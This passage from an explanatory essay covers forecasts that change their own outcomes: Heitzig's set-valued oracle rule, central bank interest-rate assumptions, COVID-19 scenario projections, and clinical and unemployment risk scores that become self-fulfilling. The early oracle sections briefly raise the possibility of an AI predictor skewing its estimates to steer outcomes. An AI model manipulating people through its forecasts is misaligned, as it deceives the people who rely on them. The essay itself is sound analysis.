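| Smallest strongly self-consistent set (0.10 to about 0.26, with points up to 0.40) | 0.22 |
| Even-handed set [0.10, 0.90] | 0.41 |

The rule that leaves the oracle no choice thus nearly halves the founder's chance of success compared with silence. Nobody intended this, and each set correctly includes the probability it leads to. A rule that is neutral, in the sense that it ignores people's preferences, can still have a large effect on their outcomes.

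### What the rule leaves open

The designers still have to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one. Heitzig calls this a real modelling decision between saying as little as possible and treating all the self-consistent answers alike, and leaves open which is better. Both rules are fixed in advance, so the oracle has no discretion, but in the table the designers' choice makes a difference of 19 percentage points to the founder.

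They also choose which kinds of set the oracle may report. If people reacted only to the midpoint of a range, there would be no overshoot, and the interval rule would report [0.10, 0.40] for the startup. The theorem doesn't apply to the reaction in Heitzig's example, because uncertainty can push the result outside the range of reactions to single numbers.

The baseline matters even more. Under the interval rule, a baseline of 0.79 leads to a report of [0.10, 0.79], while a baseline of 0.81 leads to [0.81, 0.90]. An oracle that misjudged the baseline by 0.02 could turn a discouraging report into an encouraging one. The oracle no longer chooses the answer, but it still influences the answer through its estimates, so Heitzig's rule still needs a predictor whose training gives it no reason to skew them. For this reason, Heitzig presents the rule as a complement to Bengio and colleagues' design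 and suggests it as one of the written criteria their software could use. The fit isn't exact, because their software releases one number and Heitzig's rule produces a set.

Heitzig defends the dependence on the baseline by pointing out that someone who honestly starts there and keeps asking will never reach the other answers. That is true, but the founder needs only one answer, and 0.9 would come true if the oracle announced it.

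Heitzig rejects softening the dependence by running the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable answer. With a baseline of 0.6, the nearest stable answer is 0.9, which gives [0.6, 0.9]. But announcing 0.6 would lead to a probability of about 0.54, which is outside the interval, and repeated asking would bring the forecast down to 0.1. Choosing the nearest answer would also bring back the discretion that the rule was meant to remove.

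Wide sets can also be uninformative. A founder who reads [0.10, 0.90] learns almost nothing about her prospects, except that they depend heavily on what people expect. For the authority that imposes social distancing only on forecasts above 1/2, the interval must be [0, 1], because the infections are certain without a forecast and a forecast of 1 prevents them. Heitzig argues that such an answer reflects the problem and not the method, because the smallest set covers everything only if every strongly self-consistent set does, but the authority still has to decide what to do. Narrower sets can be useful. A depositor can use the bank's interval to decide whether to move her savings if she would do so at any risk above 0.03, or only at a risk above 0.2, but not if her limit is 0.1.

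The hardest practical problem is estimating how people react to sets. Two decimal places allow 101 single forecasts but 5,151 intervals, and people's reaction to a range may depend on how they feel about uncertainty as well as on the numbers. Heitzig suggests training a network to predict the event's probability after each hypothetical report. The network's predictions are single numbers, so the operators can score them in the ordinary way, and a separate search then finds the set. But, as with single-number forecasts, the operators see outcomes only for the reports the oracle actually makes. If the oracle always tells founders [0.10, 0.40], the operators will never learn whether 0.9 would have come true.

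## Which question do institutions ask when their forecasts move people?

Central banks, public health agencies and hospitals all rely on forecasts that change what people do. Most of these institutions forecast what will happen under a given decision, such as a particular interest rate, vaccination campaign or treatment, rather than asking the counterfactual or the self-referential question. Each such forecast is one entry in a conditional forecast.

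Writers on medicine and public policy often call these forecasts counterfactual, but Armstrong and O'Rourke use that word for the probability of an outcome if nobody reads the forecast. In medicine, it means the probability if a doctor makes a particular decision, and the doctor is supposed to read the forecast. For example, a patient's risk of dying without surgery is counterfactual in the medical sense, but it may be very different from the risk if the surgeon never sees a forecast and decides as usual.

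### Central banks and the assumed interest rate

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate, the policy rate, mainly to keep inflation near a target. A higher rate discourages borrowing and spending, which lowers inflation after a year or two. The bank's inflation forecast therefore depends on its own future decisions. The forecast also affects people before the bank decides anything, because lenders and investors set mortgage rates and bond prices according to where they expect the policy rate to go.

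Forecasters have to assume some path for the policy rate, and central banks have used three kinds.

| Assumed policy rate | What the forecast describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Inflation if the bank leaves the rate alone | European Central Bank until 2006 |
| The market's expected path | Inflation if the bank does what investors expect | European Central Bank and Bank of England in 2025 |
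| The bank's own planned path | Inflation if the bank does what it now intends | Central banks of New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the Czech Republic in 2025 |

In 2025, by contrast, each US Federal Reserve policymaker based their forecast on the interest rates they considered appropriate. The published medians therefore don't necessarily form a plan that any one policymaker supports.

The assumption behind a forecast can reverse its message. In November 2022, the Bank of England had just raised its rate to 3%, and investors expected it to peak at about 5.25%. The Bank's Monetary Policy Report forecast that inflation in two years would be 1.4%, below the 2% target, if the rate followed the path investors expected, and 2.2%, above the target, if it stayed at 3%. Investors could infer that the Bank thought they expected too many increases, and its governor, Andrew Bailey, told them so directly.

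The rate reached 5.25% the following August, but inflation at the end of 2024 was about 2.5%, not 1.4%. Since the assumed peak was right, most of the error must have come from elsewhere in the forecast.

#### The case for each assumption

The assumption of a constant policy rate is easy to explain and doesn't require the bank to have a plan. It also gives a clear reason for a decision, since a forecast of excessive inflation at today's rate is an argument for raising the rate. But acting on the forecast prevents it from coming true. The assumption also conflicts with the other data in the forecast, because exchange rates and bond yields already reflect the policy rate changes that investors expect.

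Using the market's path removes that conflict, and the committee doesn't have to agree on a plan. However, investors form their expectations largely by guessing what the bank will do. In 1997, the economists Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford examined a bank that mechanically sets policy to keep private inflation forecasts on target. If private forecasters expect the bank to succeed, they always predict the target, and the bank can no longer use their forecasts to decide what to do. Publishing a forecast can also make the path it assumes out of date. Investors who believed Bailey in November 2022 would have lowered their expected path, and the forecast of 1.4% would have been based on a path they no longer expected.

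A central bank that publishes its own planned interest-rate path comes closest to answering the self-referential question, because the plan and the inflation forecast are both supposed to hold after people have read them together and reacted. The economist Lars Svensson, a former board member of Sweden's Riksbank, has long argued for this approach. Households and firms base their spending on the rates they expect over several years, so a bank that wants to influence spending should tell them what it intends.

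Critics reply that a large committee may be unable to agree on a path and that the public may take it as a promise. Announcing a path also doesn't make it happen. After 2011, Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, repeatedly published paths on which its rate would eventually rise, while the rate fell from 2% to −0.5% by early 2016.

#### Galí's objection

Even with an agreed path for the interest rate, there may be no single forecast for inflation. Jordi Galí (2011), in *Are Central Banks' Projections Meaningful?*, studied this problem in models where people look ahead. A small version with invented numbers shows how it arises. Let π be inflation, x the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, and i the policy rate. People correctly foresee next year's values, and

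π(this year) = π(next year) + 0.5 × x(this year)

x(this year) = x(next year) − [i − π(next year) − 1].

The bracket in the second equation is the interest rate after inflation, compared with its normal level of 1%. Suppose the bank announces that i will be 3% forever. Inflation of 2% every year, with normal output, satisfies both equations. So does inflation of 3%, 2.5%, 2.25% and so on, with output above normal by 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on. Inflation that starts at 1% and rises towards 2% also satisfies them.

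These are self-fulfilling expectations. If people expect higher inflation while the policy rate stays fixed, borrowing looks cheaper, so they spend more and push prices up. The usual way to rule out such outcomes is for the bank to promise to raise its rate by more than any rise in inflation. But then the rate depends on inflation instead of following a fixed path.

Galí describes three ways to combine a given interest rate path with a rule for how the bank would behave if inflation turned out differently. All three produce the same interest rates but different forecasts for inflation and output. The question "what will inflation be if the rate follows this path?" is therefore incomplete, because the answer also depends on what people believe the bank would do if the economy left the forecast path.

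The result applies to models in which expectations of the distant future strongly affect spending today, so it may matter less if real people look only a little way ahead. A bank that publishes its own path can avoid the problem by deriving the path from a rule for responding to inflation. A constant rate or a market path doesn't come with such a rule.

#### The Bernanke review

After inflation rose far above its forecasts, the Bank of England asked Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His report of April 2024 found that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate, as had those of other central banks. It recommended giving less prominence to the central forecast, which was based on the path of interest rates that markets expected, and publishing alternative scenarios to show people how the Bank would respond to different events. It left the larger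 step of publishing the Bank's own planned path for interest rates for later discussion.

The Bank has since made more use of scenarios. In May 2025, it published one scenario with weaker demand and another with more persistent inflation. In November 2025, it also began to publish a short statement from each member of its rate-setting committee explaining their vote. The Bank still based its main forecast on the market's interest rate path in 2025, so the review has changed what is published alongside that forecast more than the question it answers. If investors can learn from the scenarios how the Bank would respond to surprises, the scenarios also provide some of what Galí found missing from an interest rate path published on its own.

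### Short-term forecasts of epidemics

Central banks often combine predictions and projections in one chart, but epidemiologists keep them apart. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) call predictions "forecasts" and projections "scenario projections". Guidance for American health departments in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* makes the same distinction.

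In April 2020, researchers set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined many teams' predictions of cases, hospital admissions and deaths one to four weeks ahead. According to *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, such forecasts help with operational planning and with judging how much intervention an outbreak needs.

A short horizon also limits a forecast's influence on its own outcome. Boeken and colleagues cite forecasters who chose short horizons because unforeseen changes in public health measures would hardly affect the results in that time. Many people who will enter hospital next week are already infected, so they will fall ill even if today's forecast persuades everyone to stay home. The counterfactual and self-referential answers are therefore nearly the same. They differ more over four weeks, and more for cases than for deaths,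 which come later in the course of the disease.

### Scenario projections and how to score them

Decisions about vaccines and hospital capacity need longer-range projections. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, formed in December 2020, completed 16 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022 and released 14 of those rounds to the public. In each round, four to nine teams of modellers projected the epidemic over the next 12 to 52 weeks, for each state and the whole country. The hub produced nearly 1.8 million projections in all.

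Almost every round had four scenarios, built from two uncertain factors with two levels each. For example, a round might combine low or high vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. Each team ran its own model on all four scenarios, and the organisers averaged the teams' probabilities into an ensemble. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* reports that 11 of the 16 rounds varied vaccination. A later round, in June 2023, had six scenarios and looked two years ahead.

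#### Did the assumptions come true?

A scenario projection can miss because its assumptions were wrong or because its model was, so Howerton and colleagues assessed the two separately. They first checked whether the actual value of each factor fell between the two levels chosen for it. If a round assumed vaccine coverage of 70% or 80% and actual coverage reached 75%, the scenarios had bracketed the actual value. The scenarios did this for 14 of the 19 factors that could be checked against data.

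New variants caused more trouble. In 7 of the 14 public rounds, a variant that the scenarios hadn't anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection period. The organisers also needed about five weeks to publish projections after finishing the scenarios. They cancelled one round because Omicron arrived before they could release it.

#### Which projections did the evaluators score?

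To judge the models, Howerton and colleagues kept only what they called plausible scenario-weeks. They selected these in two steps.

1. They dropped every week after an unanticipated variant had reached half of all infections nationally. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
2. For the remaining weeks, they compared the scenarios with data on vaccination and variants and kept the closest one. If two were equally plausible, they kept both and gave them equal weight.

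About 31% of all combinations of scenario and week remained. On these, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual number 79% of the time for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths. The ensemble was thus overconfident, but the typical single model was much worse, with intervals that contained the actual number about 40% of the time.

Howerton and colleagues also used a score that penalises both misses and needlessly wide intervals. On this score, the ensemble's error was smaller than that of a simple rule that assumes no change, by 46% for cases, 39% for admissions and 58% for deaths. Its error was larger than that of the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, by 41% for admissions and about 100% for deaths, but those forecasts used much more recent data.

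The ensemble was poor at predicting turning points. It correctly identified whether numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The four-week forecasts did no better. When numbers were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning, the ensemble predicted a rise only 24% of the time.

#### How much does the evaluation prove?

If the models are good, the scenario closest to reality should have the best score. This was true in only 24 of 42 comparisons, one for each of the three outcomes in each public round. In some of the others, the ensemble came close to the truth under less accurate assumptions. Howerton and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing the scenario afterwards favours the projections, since there was only one version of each four-week forecast. They suggest that modellers could rerun their old models with corrected assumptions,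 which would separate the two sources of error more cleanly.

We can learn little from the evaluation about how readers reacted. Most of the assumptions that failed did so because of unexpected variants, which readers did not cause. An alarming projection was most likely to affect restrictions and social distancing, but the evaluators lacked the data to check the assumptions about those. When a scenario fixes vaccine coverage, people can still become more careful after reading that a wave is coming. The projection is therefore still partly self-referential, even if nobody treats it that way.

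Projections can also be useful without being accurate. Those from two rounds in the summer of 2021 were badly wrong about the timing and size of the Delta wave, but they did indicate that cases would probably surge again. Two later rounds informed the decision in September 2022 to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. To make that decision, officials needed to know the difference between a scenario with boosters and one without. Howerton and colleagues didn't evaluate such differences.

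### Risk scores for patients and job seekers

Risk scores raise the same problem with forecasts about individuals, which officials and doctors use to decide who gets help. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, build their argument on two cases.

The medical case comes from a study in Pittsburgh, where researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The models predicted a lower risk for those with asthma because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care, where treatment had kept many of them alive. If a hospital had used the predictions to send low-risk patients home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that made their risk low.

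The other case is based on an Austrian scheme that scored unemployed people's risk of staying out of work. Suppose caseworkers have too few places on good training courses and deny them to people with high scores, whom they consider hopeless. Those people will stay unemployed, as predicted. Using Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get places on the most effective courses, even though they would have benefited most. Their high scores partly reflected earlier decisions to give these workers less help.

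Zezulka and Genin consider the second error harder to detect. A hospital would notice if "low-risk" asthmatics began to die, but an employment office would see its forecasts confirmed. King and Mertens likewise write that self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals".

#### Forecasts that make themselves true

One response is to ask the self-referential question about each person, so that each forecast accounts for its own effect. Zezulka and Genin credit the philosopher Donal Khosrowi with naming this strategy "endogenizing performativity."

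The argument for endogenizing a forecast's effects is that forecasters should aim to be right and leave the choice of goals to others. Khosrowi has some sympathy with this view of the forecaster's job. Ortmann (2025) explains in *Performative Paternalism* that Khosrowi regards models as instruments for gaining knowledge and thinks scientists shouldn't misuse them to manipulate people. A forecaster who endogenizes only has to find a number that will come true, without choosing an outcome for anyone.

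To see what can go wrong in the pneumonia case, suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die if the hospital admits them and 25% die if it sends them home. Doctors admit a share of these patients equal to five times the forecast risk, so they admit everyone once the forecast reaches 20%. For a forecast q up to 20%, the resulting risk is 0.25 − q. This equals the forecast when q is 12.5%, so 12.5% is the self-consistent forecast.

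| Forecast given to the doctors | Share admitted | Deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, the historical risk | 25% | 20 |
| 12.5%, the self-consistent answer | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 20%, chosen to get everyone admitted | 100% | 5 |
| 5% if admitted, 25% if sent home | 100% | 5 |

The self-consistent forecast is perfectly accurate, but it leads to seven or eight more deaths per 100 patients than necessary. Zezulka and Genin describe it as a middling number that confuses doctors just enough to produce middling results. They object that the strategy treats inaccurate forecasts as a problem but offers no way to identify accurate ones that do harm. They also cite Khosrowi's point that aiming only at accuracy is an implicit and dubious value judgement, so his work isn't an unqualified defence of the strategy.

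A model by Góis and colleagues shows that the harm can extend to a whole group. For example, three people might be able to prevent a disaster only if at least two of them contribute. A forecast that two particular people will contribute comes true, because each knows that the other's contribution alone isn't enough. A forecast that nobody will contribute also comes true, because a single contribution would be wasted. Góis and colleagues proved that if everyone trusts the forecasts and belongs to one such group, repeatedly retraining a predictor for accuracy is very likely to end with too few contributors.

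*Making a Murderer*, by Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, proposes a different rule for tools that score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Ideally, the tool should predict only behaviour that doesn't depend on the prediction. Suppose a high score leads to detention, and the defendant loses his job as a result, which makes him more likely to reoffend. Under the rule, the score should leave out this added risk. The rule resembles Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual question. A judge choosing between detention and release would still need to know the risk under each.

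#### Forecasts chosen for their consequences

The 20% forecast in the third row of the table is false, since only 5% of the patients die, but it saves as many lives as possible. Zezulka and Genin nonetheless reject several methods that let the desired result influence the forecast.

The mildest method is to lean towards the less harmful error, for example by overstating a patient's risk when the evidence is unclear. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. This method guards only against errors, so it doesn't prevent harm from a forecast that comes true. The forecaster must also know how people will use the number. Overstating an unemployed woman's risk helps her if caseworkers give priority to the neediest, but hurts her if they give up on people they consider hopeless.

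A bolder method is to choose whatever forecast leads to the best result. Zezulka and Genin imagine modellers who learn that caseworkers in Graz reserve training for people at moderate risk. To help women, the modellers label more of them as moderate risk. Eventually the caseworkers notice that scores have dropped, suspect they are too low, and start reserving places for people with low scores, who are more often men. The attempt to manage the caseworkers' reaction changes it, and the women end up with less help.

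A third method skips the forecast and trains software to recommend the decisions that best serve a chosen goal. This at least makes the goal explicit, but people with other goals can't use the result. Suppose two caseworkers have different goals, so one has a list of the hundred neediest people and the other has a list of the hundred who would gain most from training. If a worker called Wallace is on only the first list, neither caseworker can tell whether training would help him a little less than the people on the second list or not at all.

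Others are more willing to let forecasts steer people. Van Basshuysen and colleagues count a beneficial effect on an epidemic as a success. They compare the modeller to a doctor who warns a patient about an unhealthy way of life, which is useful even if the doctor can't predict how long the patient will live. Critics whom Ortmann discusses reply that scientists who use models this way impose their own values while appearing to report facts. Ortmann argues that such influence needn't involve deceit and is sometimes unavoidable. An economist who fears a bank run makes one more likely by saying so, but saying nothing also affects what depositors do. Ortmann concludes that when every option steers people, the economist has to be able to justify the choice.

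#### One forecast for each decision

Zezulka and Genin's own proposal is the last row of the table. The predictor reports the expected outcome with the intervention, Y¹, and without it, Y⁰. An ordinary risk score instead estimates

Y = D × Y¹ + (1 − D) × Y⁰,

where D is 1 if the person gets the intervention and 0 otherwise. The score thus mixes the two outcomes according to how often people like this one received help in the past. For the asthmatics, nearly all of whom were admitted, it was close to Y¹, but doctors deciding whom to send home would have read it as Y⁰.

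The phrase "this patient is high risk" can mean that the patient will probably die whatever the doctors do, or will probably die unless they act. These meanings call for opposite decisions when beds are scarce. But a high score actually means that the patient is at high risk if the hospital carries on as usual, which is more useful to an insurer than to a doctor.

Two forecasts also allow people with different values to discuss a case. Suppose training would reduce Wallace's risk of long-term unemployment from 80% to 60%, and another worker's from 50% to 45%. A caseworker who wants to help the neediest and one who wants the greatest effect would both give Wallace the place. In the Swiss data, giving priority to high-risk workers narrowed the gap between men and women without raising long-term unemployment overall, so the two sides had less to disagree about than they thought. Zezulka and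 Genin don't expect this to happen everywhere. But even when the two aims conflict, both sides can use the same forecasts to calculate how much each would give up in a compromise.

Like other conditional forecasts, these two rely on the assumption that reading them changes only the decision. The assumption would fail if doctors became careless after reading that a patient will do well after admission, or if an alarmed patient responded less well to treatment. Zezulka and Genin think it usually holds if the person who chooses the treatment doesn't also provide it, and if the forecasts stay private or are communicated carefully. The assumption is plausible for a job centre that sends people to outside courses, less plausible for a ward where the same doctors choose and give the treatment, and clearly false for forecasts of bank runs.

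Estimating both outcomes can also be difficult, because a hospital's records contain no evidence about a decision its doctors never took. Randomised trials provide this evidence, and newer statistical methods can sometimes extract it from ordinary records if the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals commonly judge a risk model by how well it ranks patients. The standard measure is the AUC (area under the curve). For a model that predicts survival, it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that the AUC can rise because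 a model is harming patients.

In one example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, so it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it would help.

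A hypothetical example shows the effect on the AUC. Half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive for six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without. When the centre treats everyone, the model's AUC is about 0.60. After the centre begins to follow the model, the AUC rises to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

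Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can't lose ranking accuracy (AUC) in this way if treatment harms nobody and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good prognosis. If the hospital used to treat everyone, a higher AUC means that the untreated patients are doing worse, but if it used to treat nobody, the newly treated patients are doing better. The AUC can also fall because a model works. If doctors give effective treatment to the patients at highest risk of a heart attack, those patients' risk moves closer to everyone else's, which makes them harder to pick out.

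In simulations, harmful models sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped patients on average. The theorems cover a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody. They prove that the danger exists but don't show how common it is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how it could arise in intensive care. A hospital might refuse ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the technology later improved enough to save some of them, the hospital wouldn't find out.

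Checking calibration as well as ranking doesn't solve the problem. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% now survive, so a calibration check would reveal a change. But a model that led doctors to save lives would fail the same check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it can't have changed any outcomes. Either the treatment decisions stayed the same, or they changed only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. A self-consistent forecast can be calibrated after adoption and still change outcomes, but only if it wasn't calibrated on the earlier records.

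Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI still focuses on predictive performance. They recommend building models that predict outcomes under each treatment, as Zezulka and Genin do, and testing any model with a cluster randomised trial. In such a trial, researchers give randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. The trial can detect harm even if every forecast comes true. Its results also include the effects of reading the forecast, such as complacency after good news, which forecasts for each treatment leave out.
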